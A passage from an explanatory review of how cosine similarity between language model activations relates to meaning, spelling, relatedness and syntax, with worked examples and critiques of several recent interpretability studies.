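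A further test strengthens the result for Electra. Nastase and Merlo trained a network on one kind of vector to pick out sentences with the same sequence of phrases. It still performed well on the other kinds, so the vectors seem to encode this structure in a similar way even though the cosine between them is near zero.

One possible explanation is that each kind of vector has a large constant part of its own. If the constant part for averages is at right angles to the one for marker tokens, the cosine will be near zero for every sentence, even if the smaller part that varies between sentences is similar in both. Centring each kind separately would test this.

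Nastase and Merlo conclude that cosine doesn't show which features words or sentences share. Their evidence is narrower, because they compared different vectors for the same sentence. They did not test whether pairs of different sentences with a high cosine have more in common than pairs with a low one.

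## Finding out which kind of likeness the score follows

Removing the effects of length, frequency and a shared direction doesn't show which aspect the remaining score reflects. One way to find out is to score many word pairs and compare the scores with a reference, such as human ratings of how similar the words are in meaning. If pairs with high scores also tend to have high ratings, the score follows what the raters judged or something correlated with it.

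### Comparing scores with a reference

The invented vectors from the earlier example, "boat" (3, 4), "ship" (4, 3), "water" (12, 5) and "coat" (5, 0), form six pairs. The table gives each pair's cosine and two invented ratings, with ranks in brackets. The similarity ratings depend on whether two things are of the same kind, so "boat" is rated more similar to "coat", another manufactured object, than to "water". The relatedness ratings reflect any association.

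| Pair | Cosine | Similarity rating | Relatedness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ship, water | 0.97 (1) | 1 (5) | 5 (3) |
| boat, ship | 0.96 (2) | 9 (1) | 9 (1) |
| water, coat | 0.92 (3) | 0 (6) | 3 (4) |
| boat, water | 0.86 (4) | 2 (4) | 6 (2) |
| ship, coat | 0.80 (5) | 3 (3) | 1 (5) |
| boat, coat | 0.60 (6) | 4 (2) | 0 (6) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, then for n pairs without ties

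ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the cosines and the relatedness ratings, Σd² is 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. For the cosines and the similarity ratings, Σd² is 46 and ρ = −0.31. These vectors therefore follow relatedness and not similarity. The cosines lie between 0.60 and 0.97 while the ratings run from 0 to 9, but this difference doesn't affect ρ because it depends only on order.

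Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, extends this comparison to two whole sets of vectors. The sets may have different numbers of coordinates, so that nobody could compare a vector from one directly with a vector from the other. But each set yields a table of pairwise similarities, and both tables have an entry for "boat" and "ship". The researcher correlates the two tables, counting each pair once. With a for the entries of one table, b for those of the other, and ā and b̄ for their averages, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

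r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² Σ(b − b̄)²)

With the relatedness ratings as the second table, r is 0.76. Because r depends on the size of the differences as well as their order, unusual pairs have a large influence. The pair "boat" and "coat" alone contributes more than half of the sum in the numerator. Some researchers avoid this by using Spearman's formula for RSA too.

Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at the closest words. If N(i) contains the k nearest neighbours of word i according to the activations, and M(i) its k nearest neighbours according to the reference, then

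overlap(i) = |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

For k = 1, the cosines and the relatedness ratings give the same nearest neighbour for "boat" ("ship") and "coat" ("water"), but different ones for "ship" and "water", so the average overlap is 0.5. It rises to 0.875 for k = 2 and must be 1 for k = 3, because each word has only three possible neighbours. Neighbours chosen at random would have an average overlap of k divided by the number of candidates, so an overlap means little without knowing k and the number of candidates.

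### Similarity and relatedness

*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two relations that the word "similar" often covers. Taxonomic similarity holds between words of the same category that can often replace each other, such as "coffee" and "beer". Thematic relatedness holds between words that play complementary roles in one situation, such as "coffee" and "mug". Many datasets define relatedness more broadly, to include any words that share contexts. "Hot" and "cold" are strongly related in the broad sense, but only weakly or moderately in the thematic sense.

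Two collections of human ratings measure different kinds of likeness. For SimLex-999, which Felix Hill and colleagues published in 2015, people rated how similar in meaning the words were in 999 pairs of nouns, verbs or adjectives, and were told not to count mere association. For MTurk-771, by Guy Halawi and colleagues (2012), people rated how strongly two words were related. Synonyms should score high on both, while "coffee" and "cup" should score low on SimLex-999 and high on MTurk-771.

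Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested LLaMA3-70B (2024) on both collections. They showed the model a series of descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, then a new description followed only by an arrow. They used the second-last layer's activation at that final arrow as the vector for the concept. For "Earth's natural satellite", this is the vector from which the model predicts "moon". The method avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat", but its results may not apply to the activations of words in ordinary sentences.

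With 48 example descriptions, the cosines between these vectors had a rank correlation of 0.705 with SimLex-999 and 0.668 with MTurk-771. FastText (2018), which gives each word a single vector learned from the words around it, reached 0.753 on MTurk-771 but 0.464 on SimLex-999. Among the older vectors, BERT's had the highest correlation with SimLex-999, at 0.581.

The cosine in LLaMA has a substantial correlation with relatedness (0.668), so Xu and colleagues go too far in concluding that it reflects similarity instead of relatedness. The gap between 0.705 and 0.668 is also hard to interpret, because the two collections contain different pairs and their ratings may not be equally reliable. Comparing LLaMA with FastText on the same pairs gives better evidence. LLaMA does much better than FastText on the similarity ratings and somewhat worse on the relatedness ratings, so its cosine leans more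 towards similarity than FastText's does.

Xu and colleagues also tried scoring pairs of vectors by rank correlation instead of cosine, ranking the coordinates within each vector and correlating the two lists of ranks. This raised agreement with the human ratings to 0.771 on SimLex-999 and 0.755 on MTurk-771, and they adopted it as their main measure. One likely reason for the increase is that ranking limits the influence of the few very large coordinates that can dominate a cosine. The choice of measure made little difference for the older vectors. Rank correlation is no better than the cosine at telling similarity from relatedness, however, because it agrees about equally well with human ratings of each.

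A better test uses both kinds of rating for the same pairs. Xiao and colleagues ran this test on 659 pairs from TxThmNorms, in which people rated each pair on both relations. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Score | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, BERT | 0.229 | 0.239 |
| Cosine, OpenAI text-embedding-3-large (2024) | 0.347 | 0.182 |
| Closeness in WordNet | 0.620 | −0.374 |
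| Network trained on labelled pairs | 0.667 | 0.506 |

WordNet is a dictionary database that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds, so closeness in it follows similarity rather than relatedness, as expected. BERT's cosine follows both weakly and to the same degree. The last row comes from a network that Xiao and colleagues trained on about 71,000 pairs, which three language models had labelled for both relations. The network takes vectors from the same OpenAI model and eight WordNet features as input, and scores each pair separately for similarity and relatedness. Those features may explain some of its success, but the result suggests that the vectors contain information about both relations, which a cosine merges into one number.

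Ratings of both kinds also help with a less obvious problem. Suppose that a score responds only to relatedness and has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and that the similarity and relatedness ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The score will then have a correlation of about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with similarity, although it doesn't respond to similarity at all. The partial correlation corrects for this. If s is the score, m the similarity rating and t the relatedness rating, it is

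r(s, m | t) = (r(s, m) − r(s, t) r(m, t)) / √((1 − r(s, t)²)(1 − r(m, t)²))

In this example the numerator is 0.48 − 0.48, so the partial correlation is 0.

Xu and colleagues compared the LLaMA vectors with a different kind of reference, an existing dataset in which people had looked at pictures of three objects and chosen the odd one out. The vectors predicted 52.4 per cent of these choices. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and disagreement among people limits any method to about 68 per cent. To see where the vectors failed, Xu and colleagues used an earlier model of human judgments with 66 labelled dimensions, such as "yellow" or "circular". They removed each dimension in turn to find the one that mattered most for each choice. The vectors failed most often where people had relied on colour, followed by texture and shape. These scores therefore reflect similarity in colour poorly, at least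 for pictures of everyday objects.

### A model's own choices as the reference

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's vectors agree with the model's own choices, rather than with human ratings. The study used 5,000 common English nouns and collected more than 17.5 million trials from eight instruction-tuned models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025.

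In the forced-choice task, the model received a noun with 16 other nouns and picked the two closest to it. Each noun went through 313 trials, so that every other noun appeared with it exactly once. In the free-association task, the model received only the noun and produced five words in each of 126 separate runs. Each task gave about 600 usable answers per noun.

Schiekiera and colleagues then counted how often each noun led to each answer and replaced the counts with a measure of how far they exceeded chance. For noun i and answer j it is

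max(0, log(P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))))

where P(i, j) is the share of all answers that consist of noun i with answer j, and P(i) and P(j) are the overall shares of the noun and the answer. This reduces the influence of answers that the model gives to almost everything. The behavioural similarity of two nouns is the cosine of their rows of adjusted counts. "Boat" and "ship" score high if the model gives the same answers to both, for example "harbour" and "captain", whether or not it ever picks "ship" for "boat".

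They compared these scores by RSA with cosines between mean-centred activations, using 500,000 random pairs of nouns. They took the activations in four ways and averaged the correlations over all layers and all eight models:

| Source of the activation | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 natural sentences | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| "What is the meaning of the word …?" | 0.43 | 0.18 |
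| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Forced choice agreed better with the activations in every row. It averaged 0.43 overall, compared with 0.18 for free association, 0.20 for FastText and 0.11 for BERT. The average similarity table of the other seven models agreed best, at 0.74. This suggests that the models organise these nouns in much the same way, although they could also share distortions, such as the effect of word frequency.

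Agreement with forced choice also depended on the layer, and was highest about 30 per cent of the way through the network with the three prompts and about 72 per cent with averages over natural sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that this is because averages mix senses and topics. The results also varied between models, from 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions to 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with natural sentences.

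Forced choice had a smaller advantage when measured by nearest-neighbour overlap. Averaged across models, the overlap between forced choice and the activations was 0.20 for the five nearest neighbours and 0.29 for the nearest 200, while chance would give 0.001 and 0.04. Free association did almost as well for the five nearest, at 0.18. The overlap between a model's activations and the other models' activations was 0.51 for the five nearest.

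Schiekiera and colleagues also predicted activation similarities for nouns they had left out when fitting the prediction. FastText, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9 per cent of the variation. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. A model's forced choices therefore contain a little information about its own activations that the other models don't provide.

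### What the forced-choice result leaves open

The correlation of 0.43 can't show whether activations follow taxonomic or thematic links, because the forced-choice prompt accepted both equally. The models had to pick the words "most similar or closely related" to a given noun, and the prompt's worked example gave "cat" and "leash" as the right answers for "dog". A cat is the same kind of thing as a dog (a taxonomic link), whereas a leash is something people use with one (a thematic link). The advantage of forced choice over free association is therefore not evidence that activations follow similarity, even though forced choice asks for a comparison and free association asks for whatever comes to mind.

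The 16 candidates also came from a random shuffle, and the model had to choose two even if none had much to do with the noun. It therefore picked about 600 of the other 4,999 nouns for "boat", far more than are closely related to boats. Many of these choices must reflect weak links of an unknown kind.

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the advantage of forced choice at least partly to denser data. In free association, the models could answer with any word but repeated themselves, giving on average only about 22 different words per noun. Two random nouns will usually have no answers in common, so their behavioural similarity is 0, which doesn't show how far apart they are. In forced choice, each noun has about 600 different answers from the same list of 5,000. Two nouns would share about 74 answers even if the choices were random, so the similarity scores can capture finer differences.

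Another result supports this explanation. Compressing the free-association counts into fewer dimensions, which brings together nouns with similar but not identical answers, improved agreement with the activations. It made little difference for forced choice. A fairer comparison of similarity with association would use forced choice for both, with one prompt to choose things of the same kind and another to choose things found in the same situations.

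### Neighbours of different kinds side by side

Besides summarising many pairs with a correlation, a researcher can read the lists of neighbours. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) did this for the 50,265 input vectors of RoBERTa-base (2019), the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. They sorted the vectors into 200 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of 200 centres, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats.

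Seventy-four clusters were set aside because they contained mostly word fragments, special symbols or variants of a single word. Of the rest, 67 were judged clear cases of words united by meaning. One contained words for body parts, such as "legs", "knee" and "neck", which are things of one kind. Another contained "medications", "pharmaceutical", "chemicals" and "bacteria", which refer to different kinds of thing that occur in the same situations. Other clusters grouped words by grammar or form. Some held only adjectives or only verbs, and some held only words ending in "-ing", "-ed" or "-ly".

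Many clusters combined several aspects. The words nearest the centre of one were "destroyed", "arrested", "attacked", "defeated" and "detained", which share an ending, a tense and an unpleasant meaning. Colours and flavours formed two clusters, one with "Blue", "Chocolate" and "Green" and another with "orange", "chocolate" and "purple". These clusters reflected both meaning and capitalisation, which is why "Chocolate" and "chocolate" were in different ones.

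Grindrod and Grindrod based the labels on their own reading, so they also ran a statistical check. They took published ratings of thousands of words for five properties, including concreteness and pleasantness. For each cluster, they compared the spread of ratings with that of 100,000 random word sets of the same size. Concreteness was unusually distributed in 60 clusters, the age at which people learn a word in 36, and pleasantness in 27. They caution that a cluster may follow another property that correlates with the rated one. For example, their cluster of medical terms had unusual taboo ratings, probably because it contained words such as "cancer" and "tumour".

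Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, found a similar mixture when comparing the input vectors of many open models by cosine. Some tokens were the nearest neighbour of ten or more others, and these groups were mostly spelling variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". "Cat" and "dog" were closer to each other than unrelated tokens were, but less close than the spelling variants, which share meaning as well as spelling. Guha suggests that "cat" and "dog" each lean towards a shared direction for animals rather than directly towards each other, but calls this speculative.

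Both studies cover only input vectors. Schiekiera and colleagues left these out of their analysis because the vectors tend to reflect the word itself more than its meaning in context. Spelling may matter less in later layers, so a researcher working with activations should read the neighbour lists at the layer she uses.

### Overall agreement and single pairs

A high correlation with a reference shows that, across the whole set, pairs with higher scores tend to rank higher in the reference, but any one pair may still be ranked differently. In the four-word example, the cosines had a correlation of 0.71 with relatedness, yet the cosine was higher for "ship" and "water" than for "boat" and "ship", the pair rated most related.

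We can estimate how often such reversals happen. If the scores and the reference values both follow roughly normal distributions, two randomly chosen pairs will be in the same order in both with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For the average forced-choice correlation of 0.43, this gives 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. For the rank correlation of 0.771 between LLaMA's scores and SimLex-999, it gives about 79 per cent after a small conversion, so about one comparison in five still comes out the wrong way round.

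The choice of pairs also affects what a correlation means. The 5,000 nouns form about 12.5 million pairs, and most pairs contain words that have little to do with each other. A correlation over a random sample therefore depends mainly on how the vectors arrange unrelated words. Claims like "the model represents boats and ships as alike" concern the closest pairs, so neighbour overlap is a more relevant measure for them. An overlap of 0.20 means that, on average, only one of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the activations was also among its five nearest by forced choice.

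A pair of words may rank high in both human ratings and cosine similarity for different reasons. People would rate "boat" and "boats" as similar because of their meaning, but the high cosine could come from their spelling. The pair would still raise the correlation between cosine similarity and ratings of meaning.

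## Testing with pairs that share one aspect and not another

Researchers can find out how much of the similarity score of "boat" and "boats" comes from meaning and how much from spelling by also scoring pairs that share only meaning, pairs that share only spelling, and pairs that share neither. In this crossed design, each aspect is shared in two of the four conditions, so researchers can work out what it adds to the score by subtracting the scores without it from the scores with it.

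### How the subtraction works

Ambiguous words are useful here because one written word has two meanings. The table shows invented cosines for "bank".

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) in two sentences: 0.80 | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside): 0.60 |
| Different words | "bank" (lender) and "lender": 0.35 | "bank" (lender) and "carpet": 0.20 |

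Sharing the word adds 0.45 to the similarity score when the meaning is the same (0.80 − 0.35) and 0.40 when it is different (0.60 − 0.20), or 0.425 on average. Sharing the meaning adds 0.20 when the word is the same (0.80 − 0.60) and 0.15 when it is different (0.35 − 0.20), or 0.175 on average. In these scores, sharing the word therefore raises similarity more than twice as much as sharing the meaning. Anything that raises all four scores equally cancels out in the subtraction.

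The small difference between 0.45 and 0.40 is an interaction:

interaction = both − form only − meaning only + neither = 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.05

If the interaction is zero, the contributions of word form and meaning add up, as in a weighted sum of aspects with fixed weights. If it is large, the effect of word form differs between meaning conditions, and the researcher should report it separately for each one.

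### What to match

Two conditions should differ only in the aspect being tested, which is hard to arrange. "Bank" meaning a lender and "bank" meaning the side of a river share a spelling, but they also share a frequency and number of tokens, and usually a grammatical class. "Bank" and "lender" may differ in all of these, so the synonyms and unrelated words should match the original word in frequency, number of tokens and grammatical class.

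Sharing a meaning is also a matter of degree, unlike sharing a spelling. "Lender" is only roughly a synonym of "bank", and a poor synonym makes meaning seem to contribute less to the similarity between activations than it does.

The sentences also need to be matched. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared words in two senses in GPT-2-Small (2019), Llama-3.2-3B (2024) and Qwen2.5-32B (2024). One of its experiments required the word to be in the same position in both sentences, as in "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". But these models process text from left to right, so the activation for "bank" is the same in both sentences. The clue to the word's sense has to come before the word, as in "She borrowed from the bank" and "She fished from the bank".

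To control for position and grammatical role, Scott and colleagues also compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". They kept an ambiguous word only if the model's next-word predictions differed enough between its two sentences. This ensures that the clues work but excludes words whose senses the model doesn't distinguish well. In the remaining pairs, activations for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again in the late layers, even though the predictions differed most at the end. A crossed test at one late layer could therefore overstate how much word form matters earlier in the model.

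### Word form against meaning in nine models

A 2026 study applied the crossed design to 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs in nine models, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters (LLaMA-2-70B, 2023). The researchers measured neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each layer has several thousand neurons, and each neuron produces one number. The layer then converts these numbers into an update that is added to the token's hidden state, so the neuron values are an intermediate step and not the hidden state itself.

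The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which people labelled words with their WordNet senses. Each ambiguous word had two clearly different senses, with about ten sentences for each. The researchers left out verbs such as "have" and "go", whose listed senses differ mostly in grammar. They built about 40,700 pairs for each condition except synonyms. They found synonyms for only 251 of the words, which gave about 12,500 pairs. The pairs aren't independent, because each word appears in many of them, so the number of words is a better guide to the sample size.

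The average cosines came out in the same order in all nine models:

1. same word, same sense
2. same word, different sense
3. synonyms
4. unrelated words

"Bank" the lender was therefore closer to "bank" the riverside than to another word for a lender. The researchers found the same order in the outputs of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that mix information between tokens.

In LLaMA-2-70B, the average was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms. The researchers expressed the difference as a lexical contribution ratio:

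R = (form only − meaning only) / (both − neither)

For LLaMA-2-70B, the advantage of form was 0.117 − 0.076 = 0.041 in cosine similarity. R was 0.45, so the full range, from unrelated words to the same word in the same sense, was 0.041/0.45, or about 0.09. The advantage was small in absolute terms but large relative to this range.

The name of the ratio is misleading, because R isn't the share that word form contributes. If form adds f to the score and meaning adds m, with no interaction, then

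R = (f − m) / (f + m)

R is zero when form and meaning contribute equally. A value of 0.45 means that form contributes 72.5 per cent of the range (about 0.066) and meaning the rest (about 0.025), so form contributes about 2.6 times as much. This estimate assumes that the synonyms have exactly the same meaning, so it probably overstates the role of form.

R generally fell with depth. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, while in LLaMA-2-70B it stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 through most of the 80 layers. Because SemCor's texts date from the 1960s, the researchers repeated the test with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences. Form again outweighed meaning at every layer of the three models they tested. They describe GPT-2's values as a close match, but R was much higher in the second test, falling from 0.98 to 0.57, so the size of the effect depends on the words.

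In one of the paper's supporting checks, same-sense and different-sense pairs both share the word, so the gap between them shows the effect of sharing the sense. The paper treats this gap as the effect of word form, so the larger gap for nouns does not support its conclusion that form matters more for nouns. The paper also uses the gap to argue that the 251 words with synonyms are typical of all 407, but this leaves open whether the effect of form is typical too.

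### Whether the model inherits the effect from its input

A model gives "bank" the same input vector whatever its sense. If the spelling is identical, both same-word conditions have a cosine of 1 at this stage, and the ratio becomes

R = (1 − synonyms) / (1 − unrelated words)

The baseline is high simply because synonyms start out with different vectors. The researchers calculated baselines from 0.71 to 0.89 for eight models. They argue that higher values inside a model show that its layers amplify the effect of word form rather than just carrying it over from the starting vectors.

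The appendix supports this only for the first layer, and only in the six models that read from left to right, where R exceeded the baseline by 0.015 to 0.096. In BERT and ELECTRA, R was below the baseline even in the first layer. In every model, all the values listed for later layers are below the baseline. In LLaMA-2-13B, for example, the baseline is 0.82, and R falls from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.41 by layer 5. We would expect this if the effect came from the input vectors and context gradually weakened it. The order of the four conditions still stands, since it doesn't depend on where the effect comes from.

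Results for bilingual models also suggest that similarity reflects the input. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) compares Dutch and English words with the same spelling. Some have the same meaning in both languages, while others are false friends, such as "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. When the two languages shared one vocabulary entry for a word, its vectors were similar across languages whether or not the meanings matched. The vectors were less similar when each language had its own entry.

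### Neurons and features that respond to both senses

The study of nine models also looked for individual neurons that distinguish the two senses of a word. It called a neuron sense-selective if its average outputs for the two senses differed by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. In four of the smaller models, fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were sense-selective at any layer. A classifier given only the sense-selective neurons identified the sense more than 90 per cent of the time, while one given the sense-blind neurons did little better than chance.

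This contrast partly follows from how the researchers chose the neurons. Some words also had only five sentences per sense. If neuron outputs are roughly normally distributed, about 1.3 per cent of neurons would pass the threshold by chance with five sentences per sense, compared with 0.03 per cent with ten.

Switching the neurons off is a better test. On sentences the researchers had held out, GPT-2's predictions matched the right sense 73 per cent of the time. Switching off the sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while switching off the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1 point. The effects on GPT-2's general ability to predict text were small.

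The researchers then examined sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of features that people can often label. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the features active for a word responded to both of its senses without distinguishing them, and using four times as many features made little difference. The researchers attribute this to word form. A feature for the word form "bank" would have to respond to both senses of "bank" and to few other words, but one feature failed to distinguish the senses of 232 different words. It can't encode the spelling of all 232, and more likely responds to something general, such as being a verb.

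### Removing the directions for word form

If word form occupies only a few directions, removing them should make similarity depend more on meaning. To find these directions, the researchers subtracted each synonym's vector from the original word's vector and took the main directions of the differences. The table shows averages over layers. The "gap" is the cosine for the same word in different senses minus the cosine for synonyms.

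| Directions removed | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: R | Pythia-1B: gap | Pythia-1B: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

Removing 20 directions, less than 1 per cent of the total, reduced R by 37 per cent in GPT-2 and 51 per cent in Pythia-1B (2023). With 50 removed, synonyms were closer to each other than the two senses of one word were.

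Part of the increase in similarity between synonyms follows from the method, because removing the directions in which synonyms differ brings them together whatever those directions represent. Suppose "bank" is (3, 4) and "lender" is (3, −1). Their difference is (0, 5), so removing that direction leaves both words at (3, 0), with a cosine of 1. The result would be the same whether the second coordinate encoded spelling, frequency or connotation.

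An experiment in the appendix partly answers this objection. The researchers replaced the WordNet synonyms with words that were close in GPT-2's input vectors, and the resulting directions overlapped with the first set by 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.026 for random directions. The result therefore doesn't depend entirely on WordNet's list of synonyms. But the new directions also come from differences between similar words, so the objection still applies. A stronger test would take the directions from half of the words and remove them from the other half.

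The best evidence comes from other tasks, where the researchers report that filtering out these directions made word senses easier to identify and edits to a model's knowledge more selective. Bringing synonyms closer together would not automatically produce either result.

The appendix also contradicts itself about the effect of the removal. It says that similarity rose for the same word in different senses and fell for synonyms, which would widen the gap. With 50 directions removed from GPT-2, the stated changes of +0.031 and −0.116 would give a gap of 0.266, but the reported gap is −0.028. Reversing both signs gives the reported gap, and we would also expect this method to lower similarity for the same word and raise it for synonyms.

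### Sentences that share words but not meaning

Word form causes the same problem for whole sentences. "The boat followed the ship" and "The ship followed the boat" contain the same words but describe different events. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested each layer with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many of the original's words but had a different meaning. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

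Llama 3.2 (2024) and Gemma 3 (2025) made errors at all depths, most often in the middle layers. Two models trained to compare texts made almost no errors when the distractor named a different person or thing, but performed poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Because the test compares the effect of form with that of meaning, the pass rate also depends on how much the paraphrase changes the wording. The test shows which aspect affects similarity more for a given set of sentences, but not how much each contributes.

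Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, instead selected paraphrase and non-paraphrase sentence pairs so that word overlap was about equal in the two groups. The pairs came from a collection in which both kinds share most of their words. Deng measured the chance that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random non-paraphrase pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across 20 models released between 2019 and 2024, cosines between separately processed sentences gave values of only 0.52 to 0.63.

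When a model read both sentences together, a linear probe on the last token scored 0.75 to 0.96, so the models can detect whether two such sentences have the same meaning, although the cosine barely reflects it. Deng concludes that no linear probe can recover this information from separate vectors, and cites the failure of one that received the two vectors side by side. But that probe adds up a separate score for each sentence, so it can't check whether the sentences match. A probe on the products and differences of the coordinates can check this, and its scores of 0.51 to 0.64 are better evidence for Deng's conclusion. More flexible networks trained on 49,000 pairs reached 0.68 to 0.87, so the separate vectors contain some of the information.

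### Words crossed with grammatical class

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, applied a crossed design to the vectors themselves instead of the scores. They took 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and averaged each word's activations separately for the two classes. They then split each average into four parts:

average for "walk" as a verb = overall average + word part + class part + interaction

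The word part is what "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb have in common. The class part is what all the verbs share. The interaction is what remains, which is specific to "walk" as a verb. Random differences between sentences could look like an interaction, so Houghton and colleagues repeated the calculation on two halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common.

The tests covered six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, from the Pythia (2023) and OPT-BabyLM families. In the final layer, the word part accounted for 66 to 85 per cent of the variation among these averages, the class for 4 to 8 per cent and the interaction for 10 to 24 per cent. For nouns used as subjects and objects, the interaction was smaller, at 5 to 9 per cent. The word part combines spelling, meaning and frequency, so its size doesn't show which of them matters most.

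The interaction also contained information about grammatical class. After Houghton and colleagues removed the direction shared by all verbs, a probe could still separate the noun and verb uses of the same word with 90 to 94 per cent accuracy in the largest model of each family. Removing one direction for "verb" would therefore leave much of the grammatical information in place. The result also means that the effect of a shared class may differ from word to word, so a crossed design needs many words.

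The vectors can show an interaction between word and class even when the language has none. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class had strictly separate effects. At the widest layer size, 45 per cent of the networks with a nonlinear step still developed a detectable interaction, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The interaction was usually tiny.

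### Syntax against meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, separated sentence structure from meaning in DeepSeek-V3 (2024), a model with 671 billion parameters. They repeated the tests in Qwen2-7b (2024) and Gemma3-12b (2025). They used about 2,100 English sentences of 6 to 10 words. Each had a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" was paired with "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Most also had a paraphrase with a different structure. For comparison, they paired sentences at random, so that the pairs shared neither structure nor meaning. No condition used pairs that shared both, so the design can't directly measure an interaction between structure and meaning.

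Their similarity measure doesn't use the cosine between a sentence and its twin. It asks whether the twins are arranged in the same way as the originals. If sentence j is the nearest neighbour of sentence i, the researchers find where the twin of j ranks among the neighbours of the twin of i. They do this for all N sentences, then repeat it in the other direction:

similarity = 1 − (sum of all these ranks) / N²

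The result is close to 1 if the nearest neighbours always agree and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. A value of 0.7 means an average rank of about 0.15N, or roughly 300th among 2,000 sentences.

In DeepSeek-V3, similarity between syntax twins stayed above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers joined the last six token vectors end to end. It was lower, but still above 0.4, when they averaged the token vectors, which removes information about word order. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and lower again in the last layer. Qwen2-7b had a similar pattern, but in Gemma3-12b the peak came much earlier and a sharp dip followed.

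Sentence length could explain some of the similarity between syntax twins, because they have the same sequence of parts of speech and therefore the same number of words. If the five lengths were equally common and neighbours matched only in length, the measure would still be about 0.8. Shared words are less likely to explain the similarity between paraphrases. That similarity was lowest in the early layers, where word form usually has the most influence, and translations into six languages, including Chinese and Arabic, followed a similar pattern.

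To isolate syntax, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same structure, so that their different meanings would roughly cancel. To isolate meaning, they averaged the six translations of each sentence. They then removed each average from the sentence vector x by subtracting the part of x that points in its direction:

x − ((x · s) / |s|²) s

Here s is the average for either syntax or meaning. Removing s reduced the corresponding similarity, in syntax or in meaning, more than removing the average of an unrelated sentence did.

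They also ran two simpler tests. In one, a classifier picked a sentence's structure from 96 options. The other used cosines to check whether the correct paraphrase was among a sentence's three nearest neighbours. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best layer, with structure first and paraphrase second.

| Average removed | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.86, 0.55 |
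| Meaning | 0.85, 0.66 | 0.82, 0.66 | 0.86, 0.42 |
| Syntax | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.01, 0.92 | 0.01, 0.64 |
| Unrelated meaning | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.85, 0.53 |
| Unrelated syntax | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.79, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.54 |

The classifier's score of 0.85 in DeepSeek-V3 shows that the vectors contain much more about structure than sentence length. The score collapsed after syntax was removed, but this is less informative because the researchers trained the classifier on unaltered sentences and then removed the direction of the correct answer from each test sentence. A new classifier might still find traces of the structure. Meaning was harder to remove, since the correct paraphrase was still among the three nearest about two-thirds of the time in DeepSeek-V3.

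Acevedo and colleagues conclude that syntax is largely independent of meaning, but that meaning depends partly on syntax. With the neighbour measure, removing meaning affected syntactic similarity no more than removing an unrelated meaning did. Removing syntax clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases. But the table shows that removing syntax made the correct paraphrase easier to find by cosine in all three models, probably because paraphrases differ in structure and the syntactic part of the vector lowers their cosine. Meaning may therefore depend on syntax only under the neighbour measure.

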